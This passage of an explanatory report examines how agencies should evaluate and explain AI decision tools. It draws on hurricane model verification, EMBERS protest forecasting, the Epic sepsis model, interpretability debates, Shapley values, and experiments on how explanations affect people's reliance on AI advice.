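| Eastern Pacific wind speed, knots | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

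DeepMind's model predicted storm positions three days ahead more accurately than the official forecast, with errors 18% smaller in the Atlantic. The official forecast was better at predicting wind speed in the eastern Pacific at every forecast range. A forecaster deciding how much to rely on the model could learn more from this table than from a general statement that the model was the best.

Raw errors depend partly on how awkward the year's storms were, so the center also compares each forecast with a simple baseline that knows only how past storms behaved and how the present one is moving:

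skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

For Atlantic positions three days ahead, the baseline missed by 293.5 nautical miles. Against that baseline, the official forecast's skill was 72% and DeepMind's was 77%. The agency's old points system would make a good baseline for the customs tool.

The samples are small. The Atlantic comparison included 103 forecasts three days ahead and 59 five days ahead. Many were forecasts of the same storm made a few hours apart, so there were fewer independent tests than these counts suggest. The model was not yet available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific. The five-day Atlantic difference of less than five miles could easily be luck.

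The table also shows that DeepMind's position forecasts in 2025 were more accurate than the official ones at most ranges in both oceans. This contradicts Hogsett's statement in the Q&A that verification shows the official forecast surpassing any individual model. An analyst who hears a summary like Hogsett's should ask for the figures behind it, even when it comes from the people who did the testing.

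A year's average may also not show how well a model forecasts the storms that matter most. Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, tied the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, DeepMind's model matched or slightly beat the official forecast of Melissa's track, but the center's forecasters predicted its strength better than every model up to four days ahead. They had forecast a Category 4 hurricane five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a weak tropical storm.

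The center published its 2025 results the following March, so the 2026 figures available now come from James Franklin, one of its former branch chiefs. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storm positions five days ahead up to 30% better than the official forecast across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It was about level with the official forecast on wind speed, and one of the center's consensus aids beat both. None of those storms was an Atlantic hurricane; the only one of the year, Isaias, struck Florida in October, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

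Traditional models first predicted that Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the Florida Panhandle. But according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026), the center's director said that its own forecasts of the storm's strength were 20 to 40% more accurate than the model's, and that the model had predicted the track of Hurricane Simon in the Pacific poorly.

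Forecasters still add steadiness, which average error does not measure. Models can change sharply from one run to the next. Lowry describes DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell jumping about erratically, even though it ended up with the smallest errors. The center prefers to adjust its forecast gradually, at some loss of accuracy, because officials cannot order an evacuation and cancel it six hours later. An agency should test an indicator for whatever its users need, which may include steadiness.

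One model's record is also little evidence of how well another will perform, even when both are neural networks. Lowry writes that the European forecasting centre's AI model made promising track forecasts in 2025 but predicted storm strength less accurately than the simple baseline. Its developers later added a correction that cut the strength error to about a third in tests on that season. Until somebody confirms that the correction works in real forecasting, forecasters have good reason to trust the model's tracks but ignore its wind speeds.

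Interviews with 16 forecasters at the National Weather Service suggest what else they look for in a new tool. Researchers asked each forecaster about a tool for predicting either severe hail or the form a storm would take, and how their view of it depended on its technique, training, input variables, performance and developer, and on the chance to try out its output. Naming the method covers only the first of these factors. The forecasters formed their views of a tool over time. In a separate set of 29 interviews, forecasters generally preferred the term "machine learning" to "artificial intelligence".

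This is a reason for the customs agency to give analysts more than a test report. The analysts could replay last winter's arrivals, guess which ships the tool would flag, and see where they and the tool were wrong.

### Scoring forecasts of unrest

Intelligence analysts often deal with events whose boundaries are a matter of judgement, whereas a hurricane leaves physical traces that soon settle where it went. EMBERS, a system that IARPA funded to forecast protests and other events in ten Latin American countries, shows how to keep an honest record of forecasts about such events. From November 2012 it read news, blogs, tweets, exchange rates and other public sources and issued about 40 alerts a day. Each alert gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason, and a probability.

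*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system's protest forecasts were scored. The system emailed its alerts as it produced them, so nobody could revise a forecast afterwards. Analysts at MITRE, a separate organisation, compiled a monthly list of protests from newspapers, without the developers' involvement. An alert could count as a match if the protest was in the same country and within seven days of the predicted date, and if the alert had gone out before the newspaper report. Each match earned up to four points, one each for the date, place, type of event and group.

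*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) compares the system's results with IARPA's targets. In the 36th month, 87% of alerts matched a protest and the system anticipated 79% of the protests on MITRE's list, against a target of 80% for each. Alerts preceded the newspaper reports by an average of 9.76 days, against a target of seven. The average match scored 3.4 points, just short of the target of 3.5.

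These are good results, but the matching rules were lenient. The ten countries had hundreds of protests a month, so in a country with frequent protests even a vague alert would probably have matched one within a week. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore compared EMBERS with a simple model that assumed protests would continue at the previous three months' rate. EMBERS's matches scored about 0.4 points higher under the lenient rules, and a full point higher when the predicted and actual places also had to be within 300 kilometres of each other. In quiet months the simple model did about as well. EMBERS was most useful in months of unusual upheaval, when an analyst would most want help.

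The probabilities also look better than they should. The system's score for an alert was 1 − (o − p)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the alert matched a protest and 0 if it did not. EMBERS averaged 0.88 in the 36th month and beat its target of 0.85. But if 87% of alerts match, a system that attached a probability of 87% to every alert would average:

1 − (0.87 × 0.13) ≈ 0.89

In the 2014 evaluation, alerts with higher probabilities matched protests more often. This is better evidence than the 0.88, which does not show that the system separated its strong alerts from its weak ones.

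Results also varied by country. In one month reported by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 69% of alerts across all countries matched a protest. The share was 100% for Paraguay, where the system missed about a third of protests, and 45% for Brazil, where it missed none. An analyst covering Brazil who had seen only the overall figure would have expected 31% of alerts to be false alarms, when 55% were.

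Muthiah and colleagues also found that some analysts wanted many alerts that they could sift by their usual methods, while others wanted a few reliable ones about a particular country or hypothesis. The developers added a predicted quality score to each alert so users could set their own cut-off. The record should show the errors at each cut-off, since a single precision figure cannot cover both ways of working.

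Each alert also had an audit trail, where an analyst could see which models had produced it and which messages they had used, with the relevant passages highlighted. This worked especially well for the model that searched for announcements of planned protests, which produced about 68% of the alerts during Brazil's mass demonstrations of June 2013. An analyst who finds a published call to march on Thursday can cite it to her chief without knowing how the software merged its models. She also needs the monthly scores as evidence that the system as a whole is reliable, because a group may announce a protest and never turn up.

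### When a record stops applying

EMBERS's record did not guarantee that it would work as well after its software changed. In early 2015 the developers replaced the component that worked out dates from phrases such as "next Saturday". The new one did not support Portuguese, so they translated its Spanish rules. Muthiah and colleagues later found that the inadequate translation had caused the planned-protest model to miss many events in Brazil. When about a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff that March, EMBERS detected the start of the protests but not how sharply they grew. Testing the new component on a few hundred old Portuguese articles before the switch would probably have exposed the fault.

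Moving a tool to a new place can reduce its accuracy just as much. Epic, an American company that makes hospital records software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, where the figure was 63%.

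Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays. At the alert level the hospital used, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Hospitals could not have predicted this from Epic's figures, and many had no independent figures because the model was proprietary and few outsiders had tested it.

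Part of the trouble lay in how sepsis was defined and what data the model used. The model drew on doctors' actions, such as orders for antibiotics, so it could get credit for recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. In 2022 Epic revised the model to rely less on such orders, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. When a later Michigan study of the original model left out predictions made after doctors had begun testing for infection, the model's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing.

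The customs tool could have the same flaw. If its inputs include requests for extra documents, and officers make such requests when a ship looks suspicious, the tool may score well because its results match the officers' suspicions. The agency should run the test again using only what was on file before anyone became suspicious.

The agency should also retest the tool whenever the developer updates it, a data supplier changes, or new rules alter how honest captains behave. Between retests, it can keep a running count of how many ships of each type the tool flags and how many of those are found to be smuggling, and investigate when that share drops. These counts will not show whether the tool is missing more smugglers, so the agency has to continue some random searches for as long as it uses the tool.

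### Whether a tested record is enough

Some writers conclude from cases like the hurricane model that users need good tests but not explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long worked this way, citing the history of aspirin. He also argued that a hospital that insisted on explanations might get less accurate tools.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen first asks what a user trusts a model to do, and on what kinds of case, then treats trustworthiness as the probability that the model will succeed at that task, given the evidence about its behaviour. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people with new pacemakers check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop. The customs case fits the claim that interpretability is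 not sufficient, because an analyst who can read every weight in a linear SVM still doesn't know how many flagged ships carry contraband.

According to Shen, a user needs to be able to run the model at will. Without seeing inside the customs tool, an analyst could enter the bulk carrier again with six hours of silence instead of ten, then with no detour, and learn what drives the score. But however many invented ships she tried, she would not learn whether the scores were right, because checking them requires ships whose holds somebody has searched.

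Shen recognises the difficulty and distinguishes settings where users have plenty of cases like the ones they care about from settings where they don't. Hurricane forecasters have plenty. They make hundreds of forecasts a year and can check each one against the outcome within five days, and storms do not respond to being forecast. In such a field a sound record matters more than an explanation, so McNoldy's discomfort is not a good enough reason to set the model aside.

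Building a record is harder at a port, where the agency would need about 60 confirmed smugglers to measure the tool's catch rate to within ten percentage points either way. At a base rate of 2%, finding them would take about 3,000 random searches, or more than eight years' work for one boarding team. The agency will never have a record for something that happens once a decade, such as a shipment of nuclear material.

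Missing outcomes make this worse. If officers search only the 650 flagged ships, they will find 160 smugglers and learn the tool's precision, but they won't learn that it missed another 40. Searching 400 of the 9,350 unflagged ships at random would find fewer than two of those 40 on average. The agency would need many more searches to distinguish a tool that misses 40 smugglers from one that misses 80.

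When tests do not cover a case, users have to reason about it from what they know, including how the model works. Shen grants that interpretability can help here, because it may take less data and can work even when users have not specified exactly what they want from the model. Shen also notes that an explanation may be wrong, and that a weak model everyone understands can deserve less trust than a strong opaque one. Replacing the tool with a simple checklist would not improve the analyst's table of results for fishing boats.

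A tool's record is hardest to rely on when its targets are adversaries, because a test on last year's smugglers measures how the tool did against people who had not yet adapted to it. An agency that knows how much the score depends on transponders being off can expect the catch rate to fall once smugglers learn to keep them on. Without that knowledge, it will discover the drop only if it does enough random searches, which smugglers can't learn to avoid.

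## Choosing what to explain, and what explanations do to decisions

An agency that wants to know what a score depends on can use an interpretable model, which its analysts can read for themselves, or keep an opaque model and have a second program explain each score afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that only an interpretable model is good enough when a mistake could seriously harm someone. Both approaches are meant partly to help people notice when the tool is wrong, but experiments have found that explanations often fail to do this.

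### The case for an interpretable model

A post-hoc explanation is often a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, the agency could use it and discard the original. The imitation must therefore be wrong about some cases. If the explanation matches the customs tool on 90% of ships, it misdescribes the tool on the other 10%, and the analyst cannot tell which group the bulk carrier is in.

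An imitation can also produce the right scores for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, an imitation of the customs tool might attribute the bulk carrier's score to its flag because ships under that flag often go silent, even if the tool doesn't use flags.

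Opaque models also make it hard to add outside information. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. The analyst with a repair log has the same problem, but if she could read the model, she would see whether it already counts repairs. Complicated models also create more chances for error. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

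These drawbacks might be worth accepting if opaque models were much more accurate. Rudin says they usually aren't when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, such as a ship's age or its hours of silence. COMPAS is no more accurate than a model with three rules, based mainly on age and past crimes. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret its results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

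Opaque models persist anyway, partly because they are easier to sell. A company can charge for each COMPAS score, but it would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone could copy.

### Objections to giving up opaque models

Rudin's argument about accuracy is strongest for tabular data, which the customs tool uses. It is weaker for images, where she acknowledges that deep learning has a large lead, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. It also offers little help to hurricane forecasters, who have no simple model that predicts a storm's track as well as DeepMind's opaque one.

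In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warns that using transparent models to win doctors' trust might conflict with the longer-term aim of improving health care. He argues that before people give up accuracy for transparency, they should make sure their demand for it is more than institutional prejudice against new methods.

This objection matters only if an interpretable model is less accurate, which the agency can test. It could ask the developer for the best interpretable model they can build and run both models on the same past arrivals. If the opaque model catches 160 of 200 smugglers and the interpretable one catches 158 with no more false flags, the agency should probably choose the interpretable one. Rudin accepts this use of opaque models to find out how much accuracy is possible.

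Simple rules may also be easier to cheat. Lipton gives the example of American credit scores, whose developer chose a type of formula partly for its interpretability. Borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits, which does not make them better at repaying loans. The agency could show the weights only to its analysts, but smugglers might still work out a few simple rules by watching which ships officers search.

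A more troubling objection is that people may not make good use of a model they can read. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors. People may have been paying attention to the model's reasoning instead of the case. For example, an analyst checking that 1.8 and 0.4 make 2.2 might not notice that the ship's reported length is impossible.

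### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton also doubts that people who call a model interpretable all mean the same thing, and distinguishes three meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input and weight makes sense on its own. It has algorithmic transparency if experts understand how the training procedure behaves, for example whether it will always settle on a single solution.

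The linear ship score with two inputs is transparent in all three senses. With 5,000 inputs, it would no longer be simulatable, and if the inputs were obscure mathematical combinations of tracking data, it would no longer be decomposable. Lipton therefore argues that linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks. A compact network may be easier to follow than a huge list of rules.

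An SVM with a Gaussian kernel is transparent only in the third sense. Mathematicians can show that its training problem has a best solution, which the program can reliably find. A developer who calls SVMs "well understood" is right, but this doesn't help an analyst who wants to know why the tool flagged her ship.

Even a simple weight is easy to misread, because it describes what an input does alongside the other inputs in the model. In Lipton's example, a model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the weight on a ship's detour might shrink or turn negative if the developer added distance from pirate waters as an input, so the weight does not show how strongly a detour by itself indicates smuggling.

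Lipton observes that people explain their decisions without being able to describe how their brains reached them, and that these explanations can be false. College admissions officers have attributed decisions to "leadership" when the real reason was discrimination. A program that learns to produce explanations people like could mislead them similarly.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

If the agency keeps an opaque model, it will probably see charts showing how much each input contributed to a score. Many of these charts use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method adds members to the group one at a time and credits each with the resulting increase in winnings. Because that increase can depend on who joined earlier, the method averages it over every possible order.

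To apply this to a ship, a program starts with an average ship and switches the inputs to the real ship's values one at a time. The linear tool gave an average ship −1.0 and the bulk carrier 1.2. Silence adds 1.8 and the route adds 0.4, whichever is switched first, so these are their Shapley values.

The order matters in the version of the score with a product:

score = 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 + 1.2·x1·x2 − 1.0

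The bulk carrier has a silence value (x1) of 1.5 and a route value (x2) of 0.5, and scores 1.0. If silence comes first, it adds 0.9, and the route then adds 1.1. If the route comes first, it adds 0.2, and silence then adds 1.8. The Shapley values are the averages:

silence = (0.9 + 1.8) ÷ 2 = 1.35

route = (0.2 + 1.1) ÷ 2 = 0.65

These add up to 2.0, the gap between the bulk carrier and an average ship. In effect, the method splits the 0.9 that comes from silence and route together into two equal parts. This is a reasonable convention, but other methods follow different ones:

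| Method | Silence | Route | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set one input to average | 1.8 | 1.1 | How far would the score fall if this input were ordinary? |
| Shapley values | 1.35 | 0.65 | How much of the gap from an average ship should this input get credit for? |
| Slope at this ship | 1.2 | 2.2 | How fast would the score rise if this input increased slightly? |

The first two methods rank silence as more important, and the third ranks the route higher. None is wrong, but an analyst who saw only one chart might not realise that another method could give a different ranking. LIME, a popular program, fits a straight-line model to the scores of invented cases close to the real one, so its results can resemble the slopes in the last row.

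Shapley values also depend on which ships are used for comparison. Suppose the average bulk carrier is silent for eight hours and the average ship for four, and that bulk carriers keep to an average route. In the linear model, this ship's ten hours of silence add 1.8 compared with an average ship, but only 0.6 compared with an average bulk carrier. The analyst needs to know which comparison the chart uses before she tells her chief that the silence was remarkable.

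When inputs tend to occur together, an explanation can also give credit to one that the model ignores, much as ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS may have done with race. This can happen with methods that estimate a missing input from the known ones instead of replacing it with its average. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so programs such as SHAP often have to estimate the values.

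A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a model's answer, but it may not show how the model used them. Rudin presents two maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The maps look almost the same. Rudin would prefer to call many post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions", since they describe trends in a model's output rather than how the model produces it.

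Even a perfect breakdown of how each input contributed to a score would not show that the score was right. Shapley values can also be computed for a tool trained on random labels, and its charts would look just as convincing.

### Experiments with intelligence analysts

Few researchers have tested explanations on working analysts. *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2023) is one study that did, with ten British analysts from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service. They worked on a case based on a real investigation, in which someone had texted a known criminal offering to buy a gun. The analysts had to work out who owned the sender's phone by putting questions to Pan, a system that finds connections between people, phones, vehicles and businesses.

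All ten analysts saw a diagram of the records behind each answer. Five could also read about the purpose and limits of each step in Pan's search. These five significantly more often showed that they understood the system, and they misunderstood it less. They also had fewer pauses of more than three minutes between questions and settled on an answer sooner. But they did not show a significantly better understanding of the case itself, and all ten analysts reached a plausible conclusion.

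One of the five analysts first assumed that if Pan found no path between two names, none existed. After reading that Pan searched only three links away, the analyst later planned further questions to find other connections. Another analyst, who could not see this limit, thought Pan would return every indirect link and dismissed an important suspect. The description helped because analysts could learn from it what a missing result meant.

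The study had five people in each group and used one case, so a larger study could easily produce different results. People who have just read about a system also tend to say more about it, which may account for some of these participants' better understanding. Because of the pandemic, a researcher operated Pan for the participants over a video link and knew who could see the descriptions. Still, it is useful to know that analysts can understand a search better without drawing better conclusions from it.

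Hood's study of imagery analysts offers weaker evidence for explanations than it first seems to. The analysts counted four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, with help from what they believed was an AI. Some saw only the AI's count, while others saw a table of statistics for six models, learned to find the one with the best values on two measures of fit, and used its count. Hood treated the table as the fuller explanation, although it did not show which cars the AI had counted.

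Of the 75 analysts who started, 47 finished. Those with the table had an average error of 3.94, compared with 6.06 for those without it. But there was no working AI; Hood drew its counts at random from a range centred on the right answer, and a simulation showed practically no correlation between the advice and the answer. The table therefore could not have helped analysts recognise when the advice was good. Analysts who saw it also did not stay significantly closer to the AI's counts.

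The table may have made people work harder. It also displayed all six models' counts, which in the sample were 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24 for the same car park. Anyone who noticed how widely they varied had good reason to count the cars carefully themselves. Alternatively, less patient analysts may have given up when they saw the table. About 42% of the group shown it dropped out, compared with 32% of the other group, though this difference could be chance. The experiment doesn't show that understanding an AI helps people use its advice, though it may show that a demanding display can improve people's own work.

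For a second experiment, Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors to count mistakes in written passages. Half could choose between the simple format and the table, and Hood assigned a format to the rest. Of those who could choose, 68% took the simple format. Among people who were assigned a format, the average error was 4.83 with the simple format and 3.04 with the table. People who chose did about equally well with either, averaging 3.35 with the simple format and 3.46 with the table.

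However, 89% of those with a choice finished, compared with 45% of those without. This left only 14 people in each assigned group, which makes the error figures hard to trust, but the difference in dropout is much clearer. Everyone had learned about both formats, so people without a choice knew they were missing an alternative, which may have discouraged them. An agency can easily avoid that annoyance by letting analysts hide or expand the details. But having a choice did not significantly change how closely people followed the advice.

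Hood also gives conflicting accounts of how people responded to the table in the first experiment. Hood reports in the results section that a fuller explanation reduced their dislike of the AI, but writes in the discussion and conclusion that it increased it. According to the key findings, people reported relying more on the AI when they had a fuller explanation, but in the detailed results, analysts with the table rated their reliance lower (3.35 on a seven-point scale) than those without it (3.72). That difference could be chance, but the second experiment found a clearer one in the same direction. The monograph is therefore poor evidence that explanations make people like a tool or feel that they rely on it.

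### Explaining the tool or showing its results

An agency with a limited budget might have to choose between explaining its tool's scores and telling analysts which scores turned out to be right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared these options in two experiments with 1,511 people recruited online. Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

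Some participants saw a SHAP chart of which facts mattered to the AI in general, and others saw a LIME chart of which facts mattered to its prediction for the particular couple. Half of the participants also learned after each prediction whether the couple had gone on a second date. This feedback made people move further towards the AI's estimates, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The effect of the charts was about half as large or less, and it was not reliable.

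Feedback had less effect on accuracy than on trust. It reduced people's errors slightly in the first experiment and had no clear effect on them in the second, while the charts had no clear effect in either. One reason may be that feedback made people overreact. With feedback, they moved past the AI's estimate 21% of the time, compared with 8% without it, and moved away from the estimate 7% of the time, compared with 3%. After following the AI and learning that their own first guess was better, people often went against the AI on later couples.

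Explanations can even make people use a good tool less. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked 609 online participants to run an imaginary bread shop. Each day, participants chose how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. Most then saw an AI's recommendation for 30 rounds and could switch to it. Only 52 participants earned more than the AI would have.

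People who received no explanation followed the AI 45% of the time, and those who read why its designers built it as they did followed it about as often (47%). The rate fell to 40% for those who saw step by step how the AI calculated an order, though the statistical evidence for that drop was borderline. It fell to 36%, a statistically clear drop, for those who received both explanations. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation made people think they could do better themselves.

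People in another group could compare the AI's running profits with their own, and they followed the AI 48% of the time. They clearly followed it more often than people who saw the calculation, but not clearly more often than people who received no explanation. Altintas and colleagues recruited most of this group four months later than the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

In the bread shop, people also followed the AI more often when they trusted it less. When demand was very unpredictable, they followed it 48% of the time and afterwards rated their trust in it at 3.8 out of 7, compared with 38% and 4.8 when demand was steadier. They may have relied on it more when demand was unpredictable because they knew they could not predict demand either.

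### Following advice more without judging it better

An explanation can improve accuracy just by persuading people to accept more advice. Suppose a tool is right 75% of the time, and explanations make people follow both its correct and its incorrect advice five percentage points more often. The change in their accuracy would be:

(0.75 × 5) − (0.25 × 5) = 2.5 percentage points

Nobody would have become better at spotting mistakes. Mishra and colleagues found something close to this in an experiment that asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced. The participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars but were not car dealers. They saw photographs, technical details and an AI's verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars.

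Some participants also saw short explanations written by a language model. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who saw one overall verdict, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among people who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details. Mishra and colleagues count every correct decision in a two-option task like this as appropriate reliance, so appropriate reliance rose by 2 to 4 percentage points.

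But the improvement came from accepting correct advice more often. With explanations, people followed correct verdicts 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. They rejected wrong verdicts 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, but that difference could be due to chance. Every group also did worse than the AI alone, which judged about 75% of the cars correctly.

The separate verdicts had a more worrying effect. When the verdicts from the photographs and the details agreed, seeing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so they could share errors. A customs tool that showed separate scores for a ship's route and its paperwork could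 create the same false reassurance.

How much harm this does depends on the tool. Only a quarter of the port's flags are right, so persuading analysts to follow more of them would add about three wasted searches for every extra smuggler caught. The agency would accept that ratio overall, but not the higher one for fishing boats, where only 9% of flags are right.

Studies of doctors raise the same problem. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a map of what had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* does report a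 benefit, but the researchers tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that persuaded doctors to accept any advice would also have seemed to help.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) is the most direct test of whether explanations protect experts from a bad tool. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of patients' breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when clinicians saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that was too ready to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. It fell by 9.1 points when the biased predictions came with a map of the chest X-ray areas that had influenced them, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. Some maps highlighted areas irrelevant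 to the diagnosis, which was a clue that something was wrong, but most clinicians did not benefit from it.

Larger reviews are consistent with these results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many experiments) in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added nothing further. They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues, who combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did better on average than people without it, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, which is a hard standard to meet. These averages cover very different tasks, so they don't show whether a particular explanation would help customs analysts.

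### When an explanation helps

The explanations that helped most gave experts something to compare with their own knowledge. Pan's three-link limit is one example, because investigators know that criminals may be connected through longer chains. Another comes from a model Lipton describes, which predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave asthma patients a lower risk than other patients. Asthma patients had died less often in the hospital's records, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent treatment, those patients might have lost the care that was keeping them alive.

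A test on past records would not have exposed the model's mistake of treating asthma as a good sign, because the prediction matched those records. But a doctor who saw how the model treated asthma would know that something was wrong. In such cases, an interpretable model, or a faithful explanation of an opaque one, can reveal a problem even when the model tests well.

Fok and Weld gave a general account of this in 2024. As Mishra and colleagues summarise it, people benefit from an explanation when they can use it to confirm or reject the AI's answer. The explanations in the car experiment mostly described how the AI had reached its verdict and added no new evidence about the car. The screenshots that won over the university's security analysts gave them new evidence rather than an account of how the verdict was reached.

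This also suggests that explanations may help experts even when they don't help the public. In the car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice. Ahn and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which none of four types of explanation helped people judge when to trust an AI on an unfamiliar subject, but two helped modestly on a subject they knew better. The speed-dating, bread-shop and used-car experiments tested people recruited online, not professionals, so they may underestimate how much a good explanation could help an analyst. Expertise doesn't guarantee this benefit, though, since the clinicians misled by biased models had the relevant knowledge and many still didn't use it.

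For the bulk carrier, some explanations would be much easier to check than others:

| What the tool shows | What the analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| The ship sent no signal between 02:00 and 12:00 | Look for a gap in receiver coverage, or ask whether other ships nearby disappeared too |
| The score does not use repair logs | Allow for the repair she found without counting it twice |
| With six hours of silence, the score would be on the boundary | Find out whether the ship was really silent for longer than that |
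| Only three ships in the training data had a similar voyage | Rely more on her own inquiries |
| Silence has a Shapley value of 1.35 | Nothing directly, although it suggests that she should check the silence |

The first four rows don't require the analyst to understand support vector machines, and the developer could supply most of them for an opaque model too. A developer who has time to build only one display should show when the signal was missing. If the analyst learns that a receiver was broken from 02:00 to 12:00, she has a good reason to reject the flag, however persuasive the chart of Shapley values looks.

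## Introducing the tool into analysts' work

### An accurate tool that few analysts used

Hardly anyone may use a tool even after an agency has tested it carefully and explained its output well. From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Participants used points to trade options that paid out if a particular event happened, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. If an option that paid 1 point traded at 0.60, this implied a chance of about 60%. Some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, and a study published in 2018 found the forecasts more accurate than the agencies' conventional reports. Yet one insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market.

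To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or a related forecasting project (*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, 2022). Sixty per cent pointed to bureaucratic obstacles, such as analysts having no professional reason to use the forecasts. Lack of interest in numerical probabilities, mainly among decision-makers, came up in 56% of the interviews, and ignorance of the forecasts' accuracy in 48%. One former analyst had assumed that the participants were bored colleagues without real jobs. Only two people (8%) made comments that the researchers counted as complaints about transparency.

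No agency took permanent responsibility for the market, either. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took charge of it but later handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

The 8% figure may understate how much opacity mattered. The main interview question was how new forecasting projects could become permanent programmes, which was likely to prompt answers about offices and budgets. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in an intelligence report, most answers involved an account of the method. One interviewee also said that the market's output was hard to cite under the rules for documenting evidence.

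The market's accuracy is also less certain than it first appeared. In the 2018 study, five analysts read the conventional reports and inferred the probabilities they implied. The psychologist David Mandel pointed out in 2019 that these five analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. But few analysts seem to have ignored the market because they had studied its record and judged it inadequate. Nearly half of the interviewees thought people did not know the record at all.

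Many interviewees said the market had needed a senior official to ask for its forecasts. Sixty per cent would also have required analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, though others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. If the customs chief asked about the score of every ship, analysts would certainly open the tool, but they might only copy out the number.

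### Choosing the problem and the labels

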